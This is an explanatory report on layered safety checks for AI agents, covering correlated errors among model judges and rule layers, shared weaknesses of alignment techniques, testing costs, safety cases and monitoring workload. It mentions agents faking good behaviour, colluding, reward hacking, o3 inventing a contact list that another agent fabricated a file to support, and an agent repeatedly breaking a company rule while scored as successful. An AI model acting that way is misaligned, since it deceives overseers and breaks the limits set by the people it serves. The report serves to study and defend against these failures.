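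## How much protection does each extra safety check add?

Any check on payments will miss some bad ones, so designers usually install several checks. Engineers call this defence in depth and often explain it with the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, applies this model to AI with four slices. Developers first train a model to avoid harmful behaviour, then add filters when they build it into a product. After release, they monitor how people use it. The last slice is society's ability to resist harm and recover from it. Bengio and colleagues consider all current techniques flawed. For example, skilled attackers who have ten attempts can still get past models' safeguards about half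 the time. But Bengio and colleagues argue that several layers together can offer much stronger protection.

The argument depends on multiplying failure rates. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection. Safety checks fall between these extremes, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did.

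### A second judge or a different kind of check?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks on an AI agent's actions fail together. One check was a rule layer, a program that compares each proposed action with 174 text patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). All five assessed the same 1,119 actions, 560 of which they were supposed to block.

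The rule layer missed 13.4% of those 560 actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did (7 actions). If the errors of two judges that each missed 10.5% were independent, 1.1% would get past both, but 5.2% did (29 actions).

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

P is the share of dangerous actions that every check missed, and g is the geometric mean of the checks' individual miss rates (for two checks, the square root of the product of their miss rates). The ratio ln P / ln g is the number of independent checks, each with miss rate g, that would miss the same share. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge added only about a third of an independent check.

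Turned round, the formula is P = gⁿ. If each check misses 10% of dangerous actions, 1.3 equivalent layers let through 0.1^1.3, or 5%.

| Equivalent layers | Share let through if each check misses 10% | Yang's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | |
| 1.2 to 1.4 | 6.3% to 4.0% | Two model judges |
| 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.3% to 0.8% | Rule layer and one judge |

In the table's ranges, a judge's request for human review counts as a miss. If it counts as a catch, two judges are worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and a rule layer with a judge is worth 1.8 to 2.1.

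The difference probably arises because the rule layer and the judges miss actions for different reasons. The rule layer misses any action that nobody has written a pattern for, even if a reader would find the danger obvious. A judge misses actions that look harmless to it, and these often look harmless to other language models too. Using judges from different companies made little difference. GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model, for example, were together worth only 1.26 layers. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap came from some actions being harder to judge. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty.

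A check's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much protection it added. If requests for review count as misses, the three Claude judges together missed 32 dangerous actions. The rule layer caught 28 of these and GPT-5.5 caught 13, even though the rule layer missed more dangerous actions on its own (13.9%, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5). Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's miss rate to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

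The rule layer's advantage over GPT-5.5 depends on whether people are available to review difficult cases. GPT-5.5 flagged 47 dangerous actions for review. If a reviewer stops all of them, GPT-5.5 catches 21 of the 26 actions that the Claude judges then miss, and the rule layer catches 22.

### What the measurement leaves open

Yang did not test an adaptive adversary, someone who studies the checks and changes their behaviour to get past them. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Two equivalent layers, as measured on a fixed set of examples, may therefore provide much less protection against such an attacker.

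The rule layer also has to suit the task. The standard rules did not cover cloud computing and related areas, and the layer missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions there. Even if two checks make independent errors, one with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other misses.

The estimate of about two layers may also be too high. On the largest of Yang's three collections of actions, the rule layer and a judge were worth only 1.7 to 1.8 layers. All three collections came from the project that built the rule layer, and the project had tuned the rules on one of them. When Yang tested the checks on risky code snippets from another team, every check missed most of the snippets, and the errors of the rule layer and a judge were just under halfway from complete overlap to independence. Even on the original collections, Yang's tests could not establish that the errors were independent.

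Yang advises choosing checks that work in different ways and then measuring the assembled system. If the invoice system already has a model that looks for suspicious wording, a program that compares account numbers would probably add more protection than a second model would.

### Panels of judges

Developers also use panels of models to grade other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on three sets of 1,000 questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. Measured by effective number, as with the Fermi problems, the nine judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones.

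| Question set | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Expected from independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the MNLI questions, 9.1% of their answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. On the MNLI questions, removing any one of six of the nine judges made the panel more accurate.

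Changing how the votes were combined barely helped. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and using a statistical method that estimates each judge's typical mistakes. Apart from one unstable method, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Using only the best judge is an attractive alternative, but a company needs questions with known answers to identify it.

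The people who labelled these questions often disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings, but this doesn't explain most of the overlap. On 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones. On another test, where judges chose the better of two responses and the correct choice was fixed in advance, they were worth 2.0.

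Choosing checkers from different model families may also reduce shared mistakes less than a designer hopes. Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. Both will accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, and 5% if their errors overlap completely. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs from 15 open models. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to determine whether the model treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate of shared mistakes also depends on how often each checker is wrong, and a checker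 from another family may be less accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The true rate of shared errors is at least as high as the rate at which this happens. It can be much higher, because the test misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

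### How many approvals should an action need?

A company with several checkers also has to decide how many must approve a payment. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) gives an example with five checkers, each of which approves 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. The results below treat the proposals as payments and assume that the checkers err independently.

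| Approvals required | Good payments refused | Bad payments approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 76% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 37% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 1.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | 0.1% |

Each additional approval stops more bad payments but also refuses more good ones, and someone has to deal with every refusal. The best number of approvals to require depends on how common bad payments are and what each kind of mistake costs. Raising the requirement from three approvals to four refuses another 20.5% of good payments and stops another 8.8% of bad ones. If there is one bad payment for every 100 good ones, requiring the fourth approval is worthwhile only if approving a bad payment costs more than about 233 times as much as refusing a good one. Requiring all five is worthwhile only if approving a bad payment costs at least about 2,800 times as much as refusing a good one.

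Shared errors weaken the protection of a strict rule. In Li and Hai's model, each checker's judgment has a part common to all the checkers and a part of its own. If the common part accounts for half of the variation in their judgments, a rule that requires all five approvals lets through 3.8% of bad payments instead of 0.1%, and still refuses 49% of good ones. If the common part accounts for all the variation, every rule gives the same result as a single checker.

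Li and Hai measured this overlap with 174,384 votes from 28 models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, code and the truthfulness of answers. For open models from different families, the common part accounted for nearly 60% of the variation on average. Repeated answers from one model were nearly identical, so a vote among three of them was hardly better than a single answer.

The researchers chose voting thresholds using half of the test items and measured the average penalty for mistakes on the other half. A simple majority had an average penalty of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold according to the penalty for each kind of mistake, while assuming independent errors, reduced this to 52.50. Taking shared errors into account reduced it to 50.77. Over four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from deciding how much each kind of mistake matters, which a company can do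 without measuring correlations between errors.

Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote. This can happen when models share more errors on bad cases than on good ones, because a unanimous vote may then mean they all made the same mistake.

### Would alignment techniques fail together?

The training that forms the first slice of the Swiss cheese can itself combine several techniques. Dung and Mai examined seven of them, asking which would have a significant chance of failing under each of seven conditions. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models:

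- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model rates the answers according to written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, would need more development. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Representation engineering looks for patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. The table shows which of these five techniques might fail under six of the conditions.

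| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude with each other | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
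| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share almost all their weaknesses, so a company that uses all three may have much less than three layers of protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well because each covers conditions under which the other might fail, although both depend on good behaviour carrying over to new situations.

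The seventh condition is that developers are unwilling to accept the drawbacks of a safety technique, such as a less capable model. This is the main weakness of the two remaining proposals, Scientist AI and iterated amplification. Scientist AI is a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, people divide hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then use the results to train a stronger system. Dung and Mai think these proposals have the fewest weaknesses in theory, but that private companies are unlikely to accept lower performance or pay for the human work.

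The analysis is exploratory and rests on argument rather than experiments testing whether techniques fail together. Counting shared weaknesses doesn't give the probability of a joint failure, because some of the conditions that cause failure may be far more likely than others. Two techniques with the same weakness also won't necessarily fail in the same case. For example, human feedback and AI feedback are both vulnerable to a model that fakes good behaviour, but one might catch a deception that the other misses. The analysis also leaves out monitoring after training, which may have different weaknesses.

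Dung and Mai's research advice is still useful. They argue that a technique that fails in different cases from existing ones can be worth more than a generally more reliable technique that fails in the same cases. Yang's results with GPT-5.5 and the rule layer are a small practical example of this, at least when no person reviews the difficult cases.

### Can an extra check make a system less safe?

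After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned against this simple solution in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that redundancy can backfire in three ways.

The first is a hidden common-mode failure. Sagan illustrates it with aircraft engines, assuming that 40% of engine failures also destroy the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in 1,000. A plane that can fly on any one of its engines would then crash on 100 flights in 100,000 with one engine, 80 with two and 120 with three. The third engine increases the risk because the added chance of a destructive failure outweighs the benefit of another backup. According to Sagan, Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

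At a nuclear site, any new guard could secretly work for the attackers. In the invoice system, each fraud checker with access to suppliers' bank details is another place those details could leak from.

The second problem is shirking. People, unlike spare engines, may take less care when they know that others are doing the same job. Norman (2004) suggests in *With safety and security, more can be less* that this is partly why more than 100 reviewers missed the upside-down switches that apparently caused NASA's Genesis spacecraft to crash. Similarly, a clerk might check a payment less carefully after learning that three programs have already approved it, which isn't a risk with a text-matching rule.

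The third problem, overcompensation, occurs when people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan sees the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as an example. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, the second as a backup for the first. Four managers at the company that made the booster wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. The cold then caused both seals to fail. A company might similarly raise the limit for automatic payments after adding a fraud checker, and lose more money when the checker misses a fraudulent payment.

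Norman adds a fourth problem: conscientious workers get round safeguards that stop them from doing their jobs. They prop open locked doors and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. A fraud checker that blocks too many honest suppliers could encourage staff to pay them without using it.

### How strong are these effects?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards affect each other's performance but points out that nobody knows by how much. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn shows that slightly different assumptions lead to very different conclusions. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job.

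| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Each loses 15% of current effectiveness | Each loses 5% of current effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a site should stop at two guards. Under the last assumption, extra guards never do much harm but soon add very little protection. Bunn considers Sagan's assumption less plausible than the percentage-based ones, because many sites around the world employ large numbers of guards.

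More guards can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. A larger force can ensure that nobody is alone at a critical point, which limits what one traitor can do. Similarly, a company with only one accounts clerk cannot require two people to approve a change to a supplier's bank details.

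*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation in which managers hire guards whenever they think security is too low. The results supported two of them. With common-mode failure, security improved at first and then fell, because managers hired more guards than they could properly supervise and some turned out to be infiltrators. Managers responded by hiring even more guards. Shirking alone wasted effort without reducing security, but it worsened the infiltration problem because managers needed more guards to do the same work. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security either, but over time it left the system more exposed to infiltrators.

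These results partly reflect the simulation's assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a shirking guard remains at least 55% effective, so a large enough force could always make up for shirking. In Sagan's model, effectiveness can fall to zero. The simulation is more useful for suggesting a remedy. Security no longer collapsed when managers expanded their capacity to supervise along with the number of guards.

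Bunn's solution is to collect evidence from exercises in which mock attackers try to enter a site. A company can test a check on an AI system in a similar way, and much more cheaply, by running the same good and bad cases through the system with and without the check. It should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model, because *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that the same guardrails made one model safer and another less safe.

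## How much more testing does a larger system need?

Comparing a system with and without one extra check takes two sets of runs. As a designer adds components, the number of combinations to compare grows much faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three, and 1,023 groups of any size from one to ten. Fifty components form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 groups of three, and over a quadrillion groups of any size.

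Nobody can test every group of components, but a single run of the whole system tests many pairs. Suppose the company has an old and a new version of each component (the reader, the matcher and the payer) and wants to test every pair of versions from different components. It can do this in four runs instead of running all eight combinations.

| Run | Reader | Matcher | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | old | old |
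| 2 | old | new | new |
| 3 | new | old | new |
| 4 | new | new | old |

Any two columns of the table contain all four pairings of old and new. Engineers call this method combinatorial testing and the table a covering array. The number of tests it saves becomes enormous in large systems. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists tools for building such tables, including ACTS and PICT.

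| Components with two versions each | Pairs of components | Possible combinations of versions | Fewest runs that cover every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 6 |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 10¹⁵ | 9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 10³⁰ | 10 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 10³⁰¹ | 14 |

The number of runs needed to test every pairing grows only with the logarithm of the number of components, even if the runs are chosen at random. Each random run has a one in four chance of including any particular pairing, such as a new reader with an old matcher, so it leaves about three quarters of the remaining pairings untested. Doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairings, and five more random runs offset the increase.

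Covering larger groups of components, or components with more settings, takes many more tests. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) considers a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values. One tool covers every pair of input values in 180 tests, but covering every combination of four might take 20,000.

### How many factors does a failure involve?

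Testing all pairs of settings is useful only if most failures involve no more than two conditions at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo collected the evidence for ordinary software. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the failures, and the most complicated failure involved four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none involved more than six. According to *Our Research Program*, a summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, later work found the same limit of six in thousands of failure reports.

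One of their examples, a program that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help, more closely resembles an AI system. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of the faults that led to wrong plans or no plan, but only about half of the interface faults. A compound AI system has many interfaces, so relying on pairs alone is risky.

Kuhn and colleagues also limit their conclusion to software whose inputs take a small set of values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. AI agents usually meet neither condition. An invoice that an agent reads can contain any text, and the agent's tenth action may depend on the previous nine. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) adapts the method by dividing continuous inputs into ranges, but a model may treat two inputs in the same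 range quite differently.

*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) provides some direct evidence against a simple transfer. In its experiment with a program that recognises objects in images, tests that covered all groups of two, three or four factors did not reproduce the developer's quality figures. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because such a set of tests, called a covering array, gives rare combinations much more weight than they have in real use. It can therefore estimate average quality badly even if it is good at finding faults.

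A more practical problem is that an agent may fail on some runs and not others. If a combination of components makes it fail 10% of the time, the company has to test that combination 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A 50-component system would then need 261 runs instead of nine. Someone also has to recognise a failure when it happens. *SkillFuzz* (2026) points out that a tester of ordinary programs can look for crashes, whereas an agent's fault may lie in the meaning of its plan.

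Combinatorial testing therefore suits versions, file formats and tool settings better than the content of documents, and it covers only the factors someone has listed. A test of all pairs would have included the forged invoice only if the tester had listed the bank account as something that could be wrong. Dangerous combinations of permissions can also include more permissions than the tests combine at once, and finding them all is a hard problem.

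### Thirty thousand runs

Combinatorial tests can find faults, but they don't show how rare failures are in normal use. For that, the company needs a representative sample of invoices. If the system fails with probability p on each one, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once that chance has fallen to 5%, an unbroken run of successes gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. The number of runs required is

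n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this is about 30,000 runs. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 47,000.

The number of test runs needed doesn't depend on how many components the system has. A system of 50 components needs the same 30,000 runs as a system of three, although each run of the larger system probably costs more. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex agent run with a leading model at $5 to $15, so 30,000 runs would cost $150,000 to $450,000.

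Repeating the same tests is an easy way to reach 30,000 runs, but it provides less evidence than running different ones. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, analysed 456 recorded runs of an agent that handles customer service for a telephone company, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks. The agent never broke a rule that limits it to one tool call per message. If all 456 runs were independent, we could be 95% confident that it breaks the rule in fewer than 0.66% of runs. Attempts at the same task are likely to resemble each other, so Huang counts only the 114 tasks, which raises the upper bound to 2.6%.

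### Testing the parts or the whole

Suppose a chain of ten components must fail on no more than one in 10,000 invoices. The chain's failure rate is at most the sum of its components' error rates, so it is enough for each component to err on fewer than one in 100,000. The table compares ways to show that the chain meets this limit, assuming no test fails. Each run of the whole chain counts as ten component runs.

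| Method | Runs needed | Total component runs |
|---|---|---|
| Test the whole chain | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Test each part and pool the results | 30,000 per part | 300,000 |
| Show with 95% confidence that each part meets its own target | 300,000 per part | 3 million |
| Show with 95% confidence that all ten parts meet their targets | 530,000 per part | 5.3 million |

Pooling works because the company needs to know only the sum of the error rates. If that sum were 1 in 10,000, there would be about a 5% chance of running every part 30,000 times without an error, the same as for 30,000 runs of the whole chain. Separate targets require many more runs, and doubling the number of parts quadruples the total number of component runs. However, a company may have no alternative if ten suppliers each vouch for their own product and none shares its test data.

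The last row is more demanding because each of the ten claims has its own chance of being wrong. Huang proves that these chances add up just as the error rates do, so 95% confidence in each claim guarantees only 50% confidence that all ten are right. Raising the confidence in each claim to 99.5% brings the total back to 95%.

Testing the parts separately also leaves the interfaces between them untested, so the company still needs some tests of the whole chain even if every part gets perfect results.

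### Reliability that no test can show

Some systems must fail far less often than once in 10,000 uses. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

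Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough, because the remaining faults become increasingly rare. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to estimate how long it would take to find the last fault that kept each program from meeting this target. Their estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Engineers who add redundancy to a system must confirm that the redundant components rarely fail together, which takes about as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system. Suppose each of three program versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, any given pair fails together about once in ten billion hours. But if joint failures actually happen once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show none, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent when the system was hundreds of times less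 reliable than they believed.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period of perfect operation. For an observer with no other information, the chance that a system will run for a further time t after running for time t₀ without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

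After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of another 9,000.

A good record with earlier products adds little evidence that a new one is extremely reliable. By the same kind of reasoning, if a development method has met its target on all ten previous products, it has an 11/12, or 92%, chance of doing so on the next. That is reassuring for an office program, but it can't support a claim that a system will fail only once in a billion flights.

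One response is to design the system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that barred engineers from ever assuming that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. They recommend putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems, which are easier to evaluate. The short program that enforces payment limits in the invoice system is one such subsystem.

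### What whole-system tests miss

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If one invoice in 10,000 is forged, 30,000 test invoices include about three forgeries. Even if the system stops all three, it could still let through up to 63% of forgeries in general, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% get through, the company has to prepare about 300 forged invoices, and the system has to stop every one. Those forgeries also have to resemble the ones that criminals send.

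A test that checks only the final outcome can also miss problems in how the system reached it. In Huang's telephone data, company policy forbade the agent from restoring a line once it had seen that the line's contract had ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied. The benchmark counted 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it checked only whether certain required things had happened.

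One component can also hide another's fault. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests that caught an average of 28 out of 32 faults planted in agents' prompts but only 17 out of 29 planted in their tools. The agent often ignored a tool's wrong value and worked out the right one from the conversation. Customers benefit from this, but the fault could start causing harm when the company replaces the model.

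Tests of single components can reveal faults that tests of the whole system miss. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes replacing the model with prepared responses during some tests. The model then can't make up for a faulty tool. The two kinds of test complement each other, so a company that drops its component tests because the whole system passes can miss these faults.

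### Eighty updates a year

A test result describes the system as it was during the test. If each of 20 components is updated every three months, the system changes 80 times a year, or about once every four and a half days. A full test of 30,000 runs after every update would take 2.4 million runs a year. If the company relied on real invoices instead, at 100 a day it would need 300 days to observe 30,000, and the system would change about 66 times in that period.

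Doubling the number of components doubles the number of updates. If each run of the whole system also costs twice as much, the annual cost of retesting quadruples. Installing all the updates together once a quarter would reduce 80 retests a year to four. But when a batch fails, someone has to find out which update caused the problem, and urgent security fixes can't wait three months.

The company may not have that choice when it uses a model from an outside supplier. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers of hosted models change them without announcing a new version. An update that improves a model overall can make it worse at something the company needs. When *ReCatcher* (2025) compared models that write code, GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at handling missing declarations and imports. Both models are now old, but any replacement can have this problem.

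After an update, most companies therefore check whether the system has become noticeably worse, which takes less work. Engineers call this regression testing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes.

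Even this is expensive, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop. Testing fifty scenarios then takes 5,000 runs, which cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 each. Repeating the tests for 80 updates a year would cost $2 million to $6 million.

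A sequential test costs less because it checks the results after every run and stops as soon as they clearly favour one answer. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78%, which would reduce the annual bill to between $440,000 and $1.3 million. Simple tasks cost far less. The 7,605 runs in the experiments cost $227 in total, or about three cents each.

These tests are affordable partly because they only need to detect large changes. If an update raised the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, 100 runs of a scenario would still show no failures 90% of the time. Regression testing can protect the company from an obviously bad update, but it can't provide evidence about the updated system as strong as the original 30,000 runs provided about the old one.

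Choosing the right tests to rerun also helps. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single failed case is weak evidence that an update did harm, since a better model may still fail some cases that the old one got right. An average over all cases, however, can hide a serious loss in one area. The method groups similar cases, runs a few from each group on the new version, and uses changes in the agent's behaviour to predict which groups the new version handles worse. On software repair tasks, this found the affected groups sooner than testing in random order, though random order is a weak baseline.

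### When modularity saves work

Suppose an update to one of the 20 components can affect only that component and two neighbours. The company can then rerun three component tests after each update instead of 20, or 240 a year instead of 1,600. It still needs a few tests of the whole system in case an update affects other components too.

The saving depends on stable interfaces and on changes whose effects stay local. A new version of a program that reformats dates is a good candidate because its output has a fixed form that other components can check. Replacing a language model shared by the reader, the matcher and the fraud checker is a poor candidate because it changes all three at once, and their mistakes may change even if their output format stays the same. A written contract between components helps only if it covers the property that changed.

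Earlier evidence must also still apply to the larger system. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power organise such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and introduces reusable templates for AI safety cases. Each template sets out a claim, such as "the reader extracts account numbers correctly", the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them.

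The templates make arguments easier to reuse, but evidence from one system doesn't automatically apply to another. Lee and colleagues stress that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompts, tools and documents, so nobody can assess its safety apart from the system around it. A supplier's test report on a model can therefore support a claim about the invoice system only if the supplier tested the model under similar conditions.

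A safety case can still show which evidence an update has made doubtful. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes reopening only the affected claims and ranking them by their importance to safety and the cost of new evidence. If the company replaced its reader, it would reopen the claims about account numbers and about the matcher, which uses the reader's output. The proof that the payment program enforces its daily limit would still hold. This works only if someone has recorded what each claim depends on. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that agent systems may change too fast for people to keep these records current by hand.

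Adding a safeguard can also mean that earlier test results no longer apply. In the telephone example, Huang designed a gate that blocks any attempt to restore a line after the agent has seen that the line's contract has ended. When applied to the recorded runs, the gate rejected all 30 forbidden actions. If every request to restore a line passes through the gate, the new system can't break that rule. But Huang doesn't carry over the results for the other 19 rules, seven of which the agent had never broken. Those results came from an agent whose requests were never blocked, and nobody had yet observed what it does after a refusal.

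## How must monitoring and human oversight grow with the system?

No set of tests covers everything an agent will do in use, so monitors and people have to catch some failures while the system runs. Extra agents make this work harder because reviewers have more to read and find it harder to understand, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government.

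The work of overseeing the agents depends on how many actions they take, how often they interact, and how hard it is to tell which agent caused an outcome. If each agent stays equally busy, actions grow in proportion to the number of agents. Interactions grow much faster if every agent can message every other. Splitting 1,000 agents into 100 separate teams of ten cuts the number of channels between agents by 99%, which limits how many messages a monitor has to read.

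Finding the cause of an outcome can be difficult even in a small team of agents. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. To a reviewer who read only the last agent's record, this would have looked like a sensible search for a missing document.

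Better records would have helped here, such as a label on each file showing who created it and from what source. But Reid and colleagues point out that harm sometimes has no decisive step, because several reasonable actions combine to cause it. Investigators can then attribute the harm only to the group.

Reading the records of a large system can be a major project in itself. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a hack by a group of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR's small team used AI to analyse them, which cost roughly $400,000.

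### A thousand alerts a day

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 200 actions a day, and one action in 100,000 is harmful. Of the 200,000 daily actions, about two are harmful. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. The time people need to review them is

H = A × f × t

where A is the number of actions, f is the false-alarm rate, and t is the time each alert takes. At six minutes per alert, the company needs 100 hours of review a day. If one person can do six hours of careful review, that is a full-time job for 17 people.

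Doubling the number of agents doubles the number of alerts, A, and a more interconnected system also increases the review time per alert, t. Suppose that one in ten of 1,000 alerts requires the reviewer to read the records of four more agents, spending six minutes on each agent. Those 100 alerts add 40 hours of review, which raises the total from 100 hours to 140.

Even if the monitor catches both harmful actions, only about one alert in 500 is real. A reviewer who handles 60 alerts a day will see a real one about once every eight working days.

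Real monitors also produce many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI models read agents' logs. The models caught about 98% of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the measure of success instead of doing the task. But they raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so three alerts in five were false. With the same error rates, the proportion of false alerts would be much higher in a system where misbehaviour is rarer.

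### What each saving gives up

The company can reduce the 100 hours in several ways. The table uses invented but plausible figures:

- The riskiest 5% of actions include 90% of the harmful ones.
- A less sensitive monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.05% but misses 30% of harmful actions.
- A second model, which screens the monitor's alerts, dismisses 90% of false alarms and 10% of real ones.

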